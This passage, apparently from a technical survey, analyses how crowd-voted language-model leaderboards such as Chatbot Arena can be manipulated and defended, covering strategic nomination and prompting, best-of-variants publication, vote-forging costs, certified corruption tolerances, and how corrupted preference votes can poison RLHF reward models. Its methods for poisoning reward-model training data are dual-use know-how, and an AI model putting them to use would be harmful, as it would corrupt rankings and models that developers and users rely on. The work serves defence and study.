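One is strategic nomination, which means adding models to the leaderboard to help another model. Suppose each pair of three models has 1,000 votes:

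- B beats A by 550 to 450.
- A beats C by 700 to 300.
- B beats C by 640 to 360.

B ranks first with 1,190 total wins to A's 1,150. Someone then adds a copy of C, which gets the same results as C against A and B and ties with C. The copy adds 700 wins to A's total and 640 to B's, so A now leads by 1,850 to 1,830. Honest visitors still prefer B to A, and no votes are corrupted. The attack works by changing the set of candidates, whereas the limits on false votes apply to a fixed set.

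In the simulation, adding ten copies of a well-chosen model raised one target from 19th place to fourth, though most gains were between one and seven places. This assumes that each copy would perform exactly like the original, and a site could refuse to list ten near-identical models. But ordinary additions also affect the order. Including or excluding one developer's family of models moved others by up to four places, partly because of random variation. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing an influential model could reorder much of the table, so retiring old models can change a ranking too.

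The other attack is strategic prompting, in which visitors ask questions that suit the target and then vote honestly. Suppose A beats B in 45% of contests on English prompts and 70% on Hungarian ones. If 2% of prompts are in Hungarian, A wins 45.5% of the votes. If A's supporters raise the Hungarian share above 20%, A wins a majority. Each vote is still honest, but the prompts are no longer an independent sample of what ordinary users would write.

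Fleisig and colleagues simulated an attack on model rankings by adding copies of real contests in the language that best suited each target model. Adding up to 10,000 contests raised models by as many as 15 places, and adding just 500 moved some. One model rose from 33rd to 18th on Hungarian prompts. When prompts were grouped by traits such as creativity or mathematics instead, models gained up to 14 places, so checking languages alone would not be enough. Combining chosen prompts with copied models raised one target by 45 places.

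The number of strategic votes needed to manipulate a leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to its size. Two thousand strategic votes on a site with 100,000 votes correspond to about 100,000 on Arena's text leaderboard, which has more than five million. Smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are easier targets. Extra votes also protect less against manipulation if most of them concern other models, because the attacker's local share depends on the votes for the targeted models.

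### Publishing the best of several variants

Developers can gain from chance by testing several variants of a model and publishing only the one that scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of preferred companies do this, and that Meta, Google and Amazon were key beneficiaries. In its simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several private variants on the real site, and report that this can bring an advantage even when the variants are identical. Like strategic nomination, publishing only the best variant breaks the assumption that the set of candidates is fixed.

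Arena disputed both the size of the effect and the claim of favouritism. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of scatter. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. In the live experiment, two entries of the same model had scored 1069 and 1054, but Arena pointed out that their confidence intervals overlapped.

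Much of the disagreement comes from the assumed scatter in scores. The best of ten identical variants should score about 1.54 standard deviations above their average, so gaining 100 points by picking the best would require a standard deviation of about 65. The first of the two identical entries had an interval of ±27, which implies a standard deviation of about 14 and a gain of about 21 points. So 100 points looks too high for identical variants. If the variants differ, the gain can be larger, but part of it is real improvement. Even a gain of 11 points is more than five times the gap between Arena's top two text models in September 2026.

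Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected another 2,000 votes. New votes help because they weren't used to choose the variant. But if the score still includes the earlier votes, adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones would only halve the bias.

A developer could also release a different model from the one that earned the score. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, described how this happened with Llama 4, Meta's 2025 family of models. The version that did well on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires developers to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes a model if it finds they differ. This protects buyers, who would otherwise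 rely on votes for a model they can't get.

### What the defences achieved

When Huang, Nasr and colleagues began working with Arena's developers, the site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. Arena was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots, when the study appeared. The researchers did not measure how many false votes these defences stop on the live site. Simulations and cost estimates give some idea of what other measures could do:

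| Defence | Attack | Estimated effect | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend accounts that repeat one choice many times in a row | Voting only for the target | Removes about 80% of the gain in rank | Min and colleagues |
| Flag accounts with unusual voting patterns | Voting in every contest | Detection falls to about 20% once attackers adapt, which costs them less than 15% of their gain | Min and colleagues |
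| Discard improbable results | Voting in every contest | Cuts the gain from ten places to six at the strictest setting | Min and colleagues |
| Require a new prompt for every contest | Voting only for the target | Adds about $2.20 to the cost of each contest | Huang, Nasr and colleagues |
| Add random noise to the published scores | Using the standings to imitate honest visitors | Improves detection but alters the published order | Huang, Nasr and colleagues |
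| Give more weight to wins by strong models | Adding copied models | Cuts the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average rises from 2.74 to 2.81 | Fleisig and colleagues |

Discarding improbable results also removes honest votes. At its strictest setting, the filter drops any new vote against a model if the existing scores give that model more than a 70% chance of winning. If honest visitors prefer A to B 75% of the time, the filter deletes all new votes for B, and A appears to win every contest. The filter would therefore exaggerate existing gaps and make it harder for an underrated model to rise.

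Since no defence stops every attack, Huang, Nasr and colleagues judge defences by how much they add to its cost:

total cost = ⌈*N*/*m*⌉ × cost per account + *N* × cost per action + cost of learning to recognise the target.

The attack needs *N*/*m* accounts, rounded up, where *N* is the number of actions it requires and *m* is the number the site allows per account. With no defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the total was about $440, nearly all of it for recognising the target. Moving the second-ranked model to first place required opening 45,000 contests. A rule requiring new prompts would add $2.20 per contest, or about $99,000 in total. If the site also allowed only 100 contests per account, the attackers would need 450 accounts.

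A rich company could still afford this, and developers promoting their own models may have cheaper ways to recognise them. Requiring logins raises the cost of each account, but it may also change which honest visitors take part. LMArena told visitors they could vote as often as they liked, so under that policy a few accounts could cast many of the votes on one model.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest protecting against strategic prompting by giving each group of similar prompts equal weight. This would stop an attacker from dominating the result by submitting many Hungarian prompts. But if 40 languages had equal weight, each would determine 2.5% of the score however few votes it had. Attackers could then control the results in the smallest groups with very few false votes, much as they can for a model that has few votes.

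### Has anyone done this on the real site?

None of these studies documents false votes changing Arena's public ranking. Huang, Nasr and colleagues include a note in which Arena said, before the study appeared in January 2025, that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. An anonymous forum user later claimed to have moved the ranking with automated votes and made more than $10,000 by betting on it. Arena's operators replied that the site had protections against such an attack, and the claim remains unconfirmed.

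The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has manipulated the leaderboard. In the simulations, attackers who adapted their votes usually escaped detection, and strategic prompting leaves no false votes to find.

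## Stating how many false votes a ranking can withstand

In simulations on Arena's data, attackers who chose each vote based on the current standings moved models further than attackers who only voted for their target. Yet many guarantees cover only oblivious attackers, who choose the corruption before they see any data. Whether these guarantees also hold against adaptive attackers, who respond to the data, depends mainly on whether the votes arrive all at once or over time.

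### Analysing a random subsample

Suppose 100,000 people vote on two equally good models, and the site uses a deliberately bad rule that declares A the winner whenever A's total is a multiple of 100. An oblivious attacker can hardly affect how often this happens, because A's total already varies by chance over a range of several hundred votes. An adaptive attacker, who can count the votes first, needs to flip at most 50 of them, or 0.05%, to bring A's total to the nearest multiple.

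Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, use a rule of this kind as an example and propose a simple defence. The analyst collects more data than the method needs and, after any corruption has occurred, runs the method on a random subsample. Attackers can control the total in the full data, but not in a subsample drawn later. They proved that this defence works when attackers can only add data, and that methods which use the data only through approximate averages, such as a share of the votes, need no subsampling.

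Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extended the result to every type of corruption. Take a method that uses *n* data points and works against oblivious attackers. If it runs on a random *n* out of *m* corrupted points, its chance of success against adaptive attackers is the same to within τ, provided that *m* is of order

*n*⁴ (ln *d*)² / τ⁴,

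where *d* is the number of values that an attacker can leave in place of one data point. For flipped votes *d* is 2, because the attacker either keeps a vote or reverses it. With *n* = 1,000 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ votes before constants. No site could collect that many, so the theorem is mainly valuable for showing that more data can always make up for the attacker's extra knowledge.

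In their proof, Blanc and Valiant show that, after subsampling, every adaptive attack is close to a random choice among oblivious plans. A method that withstands each plan also withstands a random choice among them. For example, suppose honest votes split evenly between models A and B, and attackers can change half of them. An adaptive attacker can switch every vote for the trailing model to the leader, so that the record is unanimous, for A half the time and for B half the time. No single oblivious plan produces this pattern, but an oblivious attacker who tosses a coin between "make every vote A" and "make every vote B" produces exactly the same one.

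The theorem assumes that honest data are independent draws from one unchanging source, that attackers have a fixed budget, and that the analysis happens once, after the corruption. On a public leaderboard, models and visitors change, the site may use earlier votes to choose the next pair, and it continually publishes new standings. Blanc and Valiant cover one case in which data arrive in sequence and the attacker knows all the earlier points. But the points that attacker controls are chosen at random, whereas someone attacking a leaderboard can wait for a good moment and cast 400 votes in a row.

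### Problems where seeing the data helps

The equivalence still allows adaptive attackers to greatly increase the number of samples a problem requires, and for some problems they do. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) reports the first such gap. The problem is to decide whether the means of *d* normally distributed measurements are all zero or differ from zero by a total distance of at least *a*. When *d* is very large, the number of samples needed is of order *d*ε³/*a*⁴ against oblivious attackers and *d*ε²/*a*⁴ against adaptive ones. At ε = 1%, adaptive attackers therefore increase the number of samples needed about 100 times, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The gap remains even if adaptive attackers can only add data.

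The gap matters less in practice because the method that needs fewer samples is too slow to run on large problems, and Canonne and colleagues give strong evidence that no fast method can exploit the difference. There is also no gap when the task is estimating the means instead of testing them.

Deleting data can help an adaptive attacker even more. Blanc and Valiant consider an analyst estimating how many different values a population contains, when the values are equally common and there are at most a million. This takes on the order of 1,000 samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the deletions are oblivious, but on the order of a million if they are adaptive. In a small sample, the only clue to the number of different values is how often values repeat, and an attacker who sees the sample can delete the repeats.

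Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, constructed a learning problem that can be solved when oblivious attackers add data but not when adaptive attackers do, no matter how much data is available. This does not contradict Blanc and Valiant's result, because the sample size it requires grows with the number of possible values, and this problem has infinitely many.

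Vallinayagam and colleagues showed that the gap almost disappears in two-way decisions, and a vote has only two or three possible values. The main concern for a leaderboard is therefore that attackers can choose when to act.

### Why a limit per vote cannot describe a burst

Checking a leaderboard repeatedly, as many people do, causes errors even without an attack. A 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the truth at one planned sample size, but someone who recalculates it every day and announces a winner as soon as it excludes a tie will be wrong more often. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) notes that statistical methods for ranking models generally assume a fixed amount of data, so they do not protect against repeated checks. An anytime-valid method limits the probability of ever making a false claim, however often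 people check.

Earlier anytime-valid methods that allow for corruption assume that, at every step, it changes the probability that the next vote favours A by at most ε. During a burst of votes forged for A, that probability is 100%. If B is at least as good as A, the honest probability is at most 50%, so ε must be at least one half to cover the burst. But an ε of one half allows any probability from zero to 100%. Every possible record is then consistent with B being the better model, so the test can never conclude anything. This happens even if the attackers forge only 400 of 10,000 votes.

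The problem disappears if the method counts corrupted votes in total. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems that recommend lists and learn from clicks. The method divides each item's views into blocks and takes the median of each block, which is 1 if most views led to a click. It then averages the medians and converts the average back into a click rate. If the total corruption is *C* and there are *K* items, the bound on lost clicks grows by an amount proportional to *K* × *C*, and the method does not need to know *C*. The bound limits the loss over the whole run but does not show whether the current ranking is right.

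### Betting on each vote

*Certified Corruption Budgets* (Hamed Khosravi and Xiaoming Huo, October 2026) proposes a guarantee for leaderboard readers. The site publishes a corruption tolerance, such as 835 forged votes, next to a claim such as "A is better than B". Together, they mean that A is better than B unless attackers forged more than 835 of the votes on that pair. The probability that any such statement is ever false is at most α, which the site can set to 5%.

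To calculate the tolerance, the site imagines a gambler who bets on A before every vote:

1. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a bet size λ between 0 and 2.
2. Each win for A multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ/2, and each loss multiplies it by 1 − λ/2. A tie leaves it unchanged.
3. The site divides the final wealth by the most that one corrupted vote could have contributed, and repeats this as long as the wealth stays at or above 1/α.
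4. The number of divisions is the tolerance. If the wealth is below 1/α to begin with, the site makes no claim.

If A is no better than B, the bets are fair at best, so the gambler's expected wealth never rises above 1. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, by a result Jean Ville published in 1939. A wealth of 20 is therefore evidence for A at the 5% level, no matter when someone checks.

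A forged win for A multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ/2. Flipping a loss to a win does more, because it also removes a factor of 1 − λ/2. In logarithms, the costs per vote are

*c* = ln(1 + λ/2) for a forged vote, and

*c* = ln((1 + λ/2)/(1 − λ/2)) for a flipped vote.

With *K* as the gambler's wealth, the tolerance is

⌊ln(α*K*)/*c*⌋.

The bet size may vary from vote to vote, but it must be capped below 2, and the cap determines how much effect a flipped or forged vote can have. At a bet of 2, one honest loss would wipe out the gambler's wealth, so flipping that vote would have an unlimited effect. For small bets, flipping a vote has about twice the effect of forging one, which matches the limits for a simple majority vote.

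### A record of 3,000 wins and 2,000 losses

Suppose A has beaten B by 3,000 votes to 2,000 and α is 5%. With a bet size of 0.2, the wealth is

*K* = 1.1³⁰⁰⁰ × 0.9²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4.6 × 10³².

Dividing this by 1.1 a total of 757 times leaves 21.3, and one more division leaves 19.4, which is below 20. The claim therefore withstands 757 forged votes. For flipped votes the divisor is 1.1/0.9, and the wealth can absorb 359 divisions. Other bet sizes give different tolerances:

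| Bet size | Forged votes withstood | Flipped votes withstood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 408 | 178 |
| 0.2 | 757 | 359 |
| 0.1 | 835 | 407 |
| 0.02 | 678 | 337 |

Large bets do badly on a mixed record because a loss costs the gambler more than a win earns. Small bets avoid most of that loss but take longer to reach the first factor of 20, which the site needs just to rule out chance. Reaching that factor uses up the equivalent of 301 forged votes at a bet size of 0.02, compared with 31 at 0.2.

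Since the best bet depends on the unknown margin, Khosravi and Huo run 14 gamblers with bets from 1 down to 0.011. They reduce each gambler's wealth by its own penalty per corrupted vote and then average the results. In the example, this shows that the ranking can withstand about 800 corrupted votes, without anyone having to guess the best bet.

No method could guarantee this ranking against 1,000 forged votes or 500 flipped ones, because that much corruption could have turned an honest tie into this record. If the claim is only about which model got more of the honest votes in this finished set, the ranking withstands exactly 999 forgeries or 499 flips. The certificate gives lower numbers because it concerns the process that produced the votes, so it must allow for chance.

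If the bet size is constant, the order of the votes does not affect the final result, because the wealth depends only on the numbers of wins and losses. Attackers therefore gain nothing by saving their forged votes for one burst.

### The claim that the number supports

The basic certificate supports only the claim that A has had an advantage over B at some point. If the win probability never changes, this means that A is better. But suppose A wins 60% of the first 1,000 votes and 40% of all later ones, perhaps because a new kind of visitor arrives. The claim remains true forever, although B has become the favourite. In simulations of this case, the tolerance fell until the site would withdraw the claim, typically about 420 votes after the change.

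A second certificate supports the claim that honest voters have favoured A on average so far, which is closer to what people take a ranking to mean. In the case just described, that claim becomes false after 2,000 votes. The calculation uses a slightly different formula for the gambler's wealth, but with a bet size of 0.1 it gives the same limits of 835 forged votes and 407 flipped votes for the 3,000-to-2,000 record. Ties lower these limits a little because each one reduces the wealth under the second formula.

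### Three classes of attackers

All attackers in the analysis can watch every published tolerance and corrupt as many votes as they like. Khosravi and Huo distinguish them by what they know when they act:

- Predictable attackers decide whether to corrupt a vote, and how, before the honest vote exists. Anyone who casts votes from false accounts belongs to this class.
- Value-dependent attackers see an honest vote and can then change it before the next vote arrives, as a dishonest employee with access to the database could.
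- Offline attackers see the whole sequence of honest votes, including future ones, before they change anything.

Against predictable attackers, it is enough to count each false vote as a forged vote. Against the other two classes, each must be counted as a flipped vote, and for offline attackers the proof also requires constant bet sizes. These two classes can do more damage because they choose which honest votes to change after seeing them. Seeing future votes as well gives attackers no further advantage, much as prescient attackers could move a median no further than oblivious ones.

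A site that corrects for forged votes when attackers can flip real ones will publish false claims. Suppose the models are equally good and an attacker flips B's first 100 wins to A. By then about 100 honest votes for A have also arrived, so the record shows about 200 straight wins for A. At a bet size of 0.2, the gambler's wealth is 1.1²⁰⁰. Dividing by 1.1 for each of the 100 corrupted votes, the correction for forgeries, still leaves about 13,800, far above the threshold of 20. Dividing by 1.1/0.9 each time, the correction for flips, leaves only 0.37, so the site correctly makes no claim.

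### How fast the tolerance can grow

If the honest votes are independent, there are no ties, and A's margin is δ, the tolerance of any valid method can grow in the long run by at most 2δ forged votes, or δ flipped votes, for each recorded vote. The site can bring Khosravi and Huo's tolerance as close to these rates as it wishes by including small enough bets.

The argument for the upper limit resembles the mirror argument. If two models are equally good and attackers forge 20% of all votes in A's favor, A's share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. This record looks the same as an honest one in which A has a margin of ten percentage points over half. A method that reports that the honest ranking can withstand more than 20% forged votes would wrongly report the same for the forged one, where 20% was enough to create A's lead.

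The number of votes required is of order

ln(1/α)/δ² + *b*/δ

for a tolerance of *b* votes. The first term is the price of ruling out chance, and the second is the price of robustness. In simulations with an honest win probability of 0.60, the first certificate appeared after 208 votes on average. A tolerance of 100 forged votes took 944 votes, and a tolerance of 400 took 2,739. When the win probability was 0.52, the first certificate took 4,866 votes and a tolerance of 400 forgeries took 20,936.

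When two models are nearly tied, the first term alone requires an impractical number of votes. The gap between Arena's top two text models in September 2026 corresponds to *p* = 0.503. At that value, Khosravi and Huo's lower bound means that any valid method needs, on average, at least about 166,000 votes on the pair before it can name the better model, even with a tolerance of zero.

### The price of choosing the best of several variants

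Certificates also need a correction when a developer publishes the best of several variants. In a simulation with 27 variants, none better than the rival, publishing the first to earn a certificate led to a false claim 52% of the time. The rate was 23% with nine variants and 9% with three.

The correction is to raise the threshold from 1/α to *V*/α, where *V* is the number of variants. This brought the rate of false claims down to between 2.5% and 2.8% in all three cases. It also lowers the tolerance by about (ln *V*)/*c* votes. With 27 variants and a bet size of 0.2, the 3,000-to-2,000 record withstands 723 forged votes instead of 757. The reduction is modest for a clear winner, but it could leave a narrow winner with no tolerance at all. Khosravi and Huo also show that a much smaller correction would not be enough.

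The developer can add and drop variants as results come in, but has to fix the maximum number in advance. A site that applies the correction therefore needs developers to register that maximum.

### Replays with rigged votes

To see how the certificates behave on realistic data, Khosravi and Huo took three nearly tied pairs from Arena, each with more than 6,000 votes. They repeatedly drew new samples from the recorded votes and added an attacker who favoured the slightly worse model. A method fails when it certifies that model as the better one. The table gives the failure rates with 0, 100 and 400 corrupted votes:

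| Method | Forged votes in one burst | Flipped votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 95% interval, rechecked every 50 votes | 7%, 40%, 100% | 7%, 100%, 100% |
| Betting without allowance for corruption | 0%, 22%, 99% | 0%, 100%, 100% |
| Test with a limit on corruption per vote | 1%, 13%, 28% | 1%, 100%, 100% |
| Certificate for forged votes | 0%, 1%, 1% | 0%, 100%, 100% |
| Certificate for flipped votes | 0%, 1%, 1% | 0%, 1%, 1% |

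Even with no attack, the ordinary interval fails more than 5% of the time because of the repeated checks. The test with a limit per vote fails when forged votes arrive in bursts, even though Khosravi and Huo gave it the attackers' true budget. It worked when they spread the same forged votes randomly over time.

A certificate that never named a winner would also score perfectly in this table, so the replays need to be read alongside the tolerances the method gives on real votes.

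### What 1.8 million Arena votes support

Khosravi and Huo applied the method to votes that Arena collected between April 2023 and August 2024. The table includes some of the most frequently compared pairs. Its last column gives the number of forged votes that an ordinary 95% interval absorbs when an analyst calculates it once, on all the votes:

| Claim | Votes | Wins minus losses | Forged votes withstood | Flipped votes withstood | Forged votes, single check |
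|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B over Llama 3 8B | 14,858 | 2,287 | 2,056 | 1,009 | 2,139 |
| Claude 3 Opus over Llama 3 70B | 11,971 | 1,304 | 1,053 | 517 | 1,143 |
| Llama 3 70B over Reka Core | 8,446 | 298 | 80 | 39 | 158 |
| Claude 3 Opus over GPT-4 (January 2024 preview) | 7,190 | 222 | 11 | 5 | 87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro over Claude 3 Opus | 6,324 | 146 | none certified | none certified | 19 |
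| GPT-4 Turbo over Claude 3 Opus | 6,470 | 69 | none certified | none certified | none |

Sensitivity studies, which look for the number of votes that would change a finished ranking, produce figures like those in the last column. For claims that withstand more than 500 forged votes, the certified tolerance is 90% to 97% of that number. Protecting against repeated checks and well-timed attacks therefore lowers the tolerance only slightly when one model is clearly ahead, but can remove most or all of it for close pairs.

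Each of these claims is about one pair. A leaderboard contains many such claims, and each adds to the chance that at least one is wrong. Khosravi and Huo therefore also calculated tolerances that hold simultaneously for all 16,512 ordered pairs of the 129 models, using the last 120 days of votes. These tolerances count corrupted votes on all pairs combined, so attackers cannot evade them by concentrating on one pair. Only 3,926 of the ordered pairs had any votes in that period, and the method certified 613.

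The claim that GPT-4o is better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet is among those that could not be certified. Taken alone, the claim, which rests on 5,868 votes, withstands 53 forged votes or 26 flipped ones, but no tolerance remains after the allowance for all the other pairs. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4 Turbo can still be certified, though the allowance reduces its tolerance from 345 forged votes to 225. The tolerance would have been 280 if the claims had covered only the ten models in the published table, but the researchers chose those models after seeing the votes, so the guarantee would not apply. A site that wants higher tolerances has to choose a few claims before it sees the votes.

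The same method works for test questions instead of votes. A developer who has seen the questions in advance resembles an offline attacker, because the developer can train a model on exactly the questions the model would otherwise get wrong. On five benchmarks for leading models, the method could not certify which of the top two models ranked higher when it considered all pairs together. No ranking claim among the top five models withstood more than seven contaminated questions.

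### Attacks on true claims, and other limits

The guarantee prevents false claims, but attackers can still stop a site from making true ones. Each forged vote against the leader lowers the tolerance by about one vote. It would take 1,986 such votes to remove the certificate for Llama 3 70B over Llama 3 8B, but only about 50 to remove the one for GPT-4o over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, taken as a single claim. A missing certificate may therefore mean that the models are close, there are too few votes, or someone has attacked the leader.

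A tolerance is measured in votes, and one person with many accounts can cast many votes, so Khosravi and Huo recommend reading it alongside the cost of an account. On a site that pairs models at random, an attacker also has to open many contests to get a particular pair. The two Llama models met in about 0.8% of the recorded contests, and at that rate an attacker would have to open roughly 250,000 contests to judge the pair 2,056 times.

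Each certificate uses only direct votes between two models, so unlike the Bradley–Terry model, it leaves rarely compared pairs undecided. However, it does not depend on Bradley–Terry's assumptions, and votes on other pairs cannot change the evidence for a claim.

The guarantee does not cover suppressed votes. If someone keeps honest votes for B out of the record, there is no forged or flipped vote to count. Khosravi and Huo list this as an open problem, along with whether varying bet sizes are safe against offline attackers. All of their tests use simulated attacks because real attack logs are not public.

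The guarantee can cover votes on hand-picked prompts, even if the people who cast them vote honestly. The proof for forged votes does not restrict how attackers determine the votes they add, so a site can count every vote from a campaign that uses hand-picked prompts towards the tolerance. The guarantee does not protect against a mistaken preference shared by ordinary visitors, because enough votes will then give the worse model a high tolerance.

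## When corrupted votes also train the models

A guarantee that tolerates some corrupted votes covers only claims about finished models. But many developers also train their models on people's votes, so false votes can change the models themselves as well as their ranking.

The usual way to train a language model on votes is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and their votes train a reward model, a neural network that scores any answer to any prompt. The reward model generally uses the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to answers instead of models. The developer then adjusts the language model until its answers score highly, or has it write several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

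### Why optimization amplifies errors

Each vote adjusts many of a reward model's millions or billions of parameters, so votes on one kind of answer also affect the scores of answers that nobody has compared. Attackers can also concentrate on one topic, much as they can concentrate on one model. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 votes in a training set concern one medical question, and honest raters prefer cautious answers to confident ones by 150 to 50. Flipping 51 of the votes for cautious answers reverses the majority on that question but corrupts only about 0.05% of the data.

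Training a language model on the reward model's scores makes the errors worse. Suppose a language model writes 64 equally good answers, and the reward model's errors are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring answer is then overrated by about 2.3 points on average, much as the top-scoring of several variants tends to be overrated on a leaderboard. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) describes the same effect in training. A language model trained to score highly drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates, which amplifies the errors instead of averaging them out.

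Ten candidates trained on the same reward model can share a flaw caused by the same false votes. If the developer also uses that reward model to rank them, the candidate that shows the flaw most strongly may come first. More test prompts would not correct this, because the same votes caused the errors in both the candidates and the ranking.

Disagreement among several reward models may be a warning sign. Formenti and colleagues trained one language model to write answers that a group of reward models would agree on, and another to write alternatives that the group would disagree on as much as possible. In small experiments with an artificial judge in place of people, this produced more pairs for which the group's average prediction reversed a clear preference. A developer could send such pairs to human raters. But the researchers note that the reward models may all agree on a wrong answer.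 This seems especially likely if they all learned from the same false votes.

### The median of each coordinate

A simpler kind of reward model scores each answer as a weighted sum of *d* features, such as its length or politeness. If the analyst fits separate weights for each rater, an obvious defence is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median weight across raters for each feature.

For a single feature with normally distributed honest weights, 10% forged raters can move the median by 0.14 standard deviations. For small ε the bias is roughly √(π/2) × ε, or 1.25ε, the figure that *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) gives for a median in one dimension. With many features, the same forged raters can push every median at once. By Pythagoras's theorem, the total distance between the honest weights and the estimated ones then grows with the square root of *d*:

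| Features (*d*) | Bias in each median | Total bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 14 |

The survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) gives this worst-case error as proportional to ε√*d*, even with unlimited data. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the raters' lists of weights, can do just as badly.

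This bias can decide a comparison between two answers. Suppose there are 100 features, honest raters' weights on each vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and answer A scores 0.1 higher than answer B on every feature. The difference in reward between A and B then also has a standard deviation of 1 among honest raters. If the forged raters shift the estimated weight on every feature by 0.14 in the same direction, they shift the estimated difference in reward by 100 × 0.1 × 0.14 = 1.4.

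The analyst can avoid this by first computing each rater's reward difference between A and B, then taking the median of those differences. The forged raters can then move the result by only 0.14. This works for a choice between two finished models because only one difference matters. Avoiding the problem is harder when the weights will train a language model, because the model may exploit an error in any combination of features.

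The Tukey median solves the harder problem in principle, but computing it is NP-hard in general. It finds a single set of weights that is close to the median in every direction, so its error is proportional to ε and does not grow with *d*. Diakonikolas and Kane describe faster methods, first published in 2016, whose error also does not grow with *d*. One of these methods removes outliers in rounds.

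These methods have to analyse raters as a group, because a forged rater can look normal individually. In the example, forged raters could copy the size of an honest rater's deviation from the median on each feature, but make every deviation positive. Each would be as far from the centre as a typical honest rater, but together they would move every median by 0.11. The methods also need assumptions about honest raters. If the analyst knows only that the spread of honest raters' weights is limited, the best possible error is proportional to √ε rather than ε. For ε = 10%, that is 0.32 instead of 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

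### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses the coordinate-wise median to address a different problem, in which raters have genuinely different tastes and may lie to pull the result towards their own.

An example adapted from theirs has three raters and two features, detail and warmth. Rater 1 values only detail, with weights (1, 0), rater 2 values only warmth (0, 1), and rater 3 values both equally (0.5, 0.5). Answer A has 0.5 of each feature, while B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. The raters' total reward is 1.5 for A and 1.125 for B, so A is better for the group.

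Rater 1 prefers B. If rater 1 votes as though warmth were a fault, with weights of (1, −1), A's total falls to 1.0 and B wins. The lie doesn't change the median weights of (0.5, 0.5), so a choice based on them is still A. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that when a method adds up rewards, a single lying rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad, for example by exaggerating a feature that nobody cares about.

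Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, chooses a policy, which is a rule for producing answers, such as a language model:

1. For each rater, find the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the weights that make that rater's votes most probable.
2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, containing all the weights that are plausible given the rater's limited number of votes.
3. Pick one plausible list of weights for each rater and take the coordinate-wise median. Do this for every possible combination, which gives a set of plausible medians.
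4. For each policy, find its lowest expected reward under any of these medians.
5. Choose the policy for which this lowest reward is highest.

Like the methods that pool votes by rater, this method gives someone who votes a thousand times no more weight than any other rater. The pessimism in steps 4 and 5 keeps it from choosing a policy that looks good only because the votes provide little information about that policy.

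### What the guarantee needs

A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever do better by lying. The Pessimistic Median is only approximately strategyproof. With *k* raters who each judge *n* pairs, the most that a rater can expect to gain by lying is, with probability at least 1 − η, proportional to

κ√((*d* + log(*k*/η))/*n*),

where κ is larger when the pairs shown to that rater reveal less about some of the available policies. Raters can't influence κ by voting, since it depends only on which pairs they see. Four times as many votes per rater roughly halve the possible gain.

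If raters are honest, the chosen policy falls short of the best average reward by at most an amount proportional to

√(*d* log(*k*/η)/*k*) + *k*κ\*√((*d* + log(*k*/η))/*n*),

where κ\* measures how little the votes reveal about the best policy. The same bound holds if every rater follows a strategy that is at least as good as any other, whatever the rest do. The first term comes from using the median instead of the average, and it shrinks as more raters take part. The second comes from uncertainty about each rater's weights, and it grows with the number of raters unless each of them also judges more pairs. With ten features and 1,000 raters, the first term is about 0.1 before constants and logarithms. Bringing the second down to 0.1 as well would take about a billion votes from each rater, if κ\* is 1.

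The guarantee assumes that honest votes follow the Bradley–Terry model and that rewards are weighted sums of known features. It also assumes that the available policies cover every combination of feature values within some upper and lower limits, so the developer can turn each feature up or down without affecting the others.

A developer choosing between finished models can't set each feature separately, and raters may then gain by lying even when the analyst knows everyone's reported weights exactly. Suppose model A has 1 unit of detail and no warmth, and model B has 1 unit of warmth and no detail. Three raters' true weights on detail and warmth are (0.4, 0.3), (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.9). The medians are 0.4 for detail and 0.5 for warmth, so B wins, and B also has the higher total reward. But rater 1 slightly prefers A. By reporting (1, 0.3), rater 1 raises the median for detail to 1, and A wins.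 If the developer could set each feature separately, it would turn both up whether or not rater 1 lied, so rater 1 would gain nothing by lying.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without this assumption, any exactly strategyproof method can end up with a policy *k* times worse than the best one, where *k* is the number of raters. With 100 raters, the group may get as little as 1% of the reward it could have had. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. That voter's favourite may be worthless to everyone else, and the two options may be worthless to all.

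### Strategic raters and adversaries

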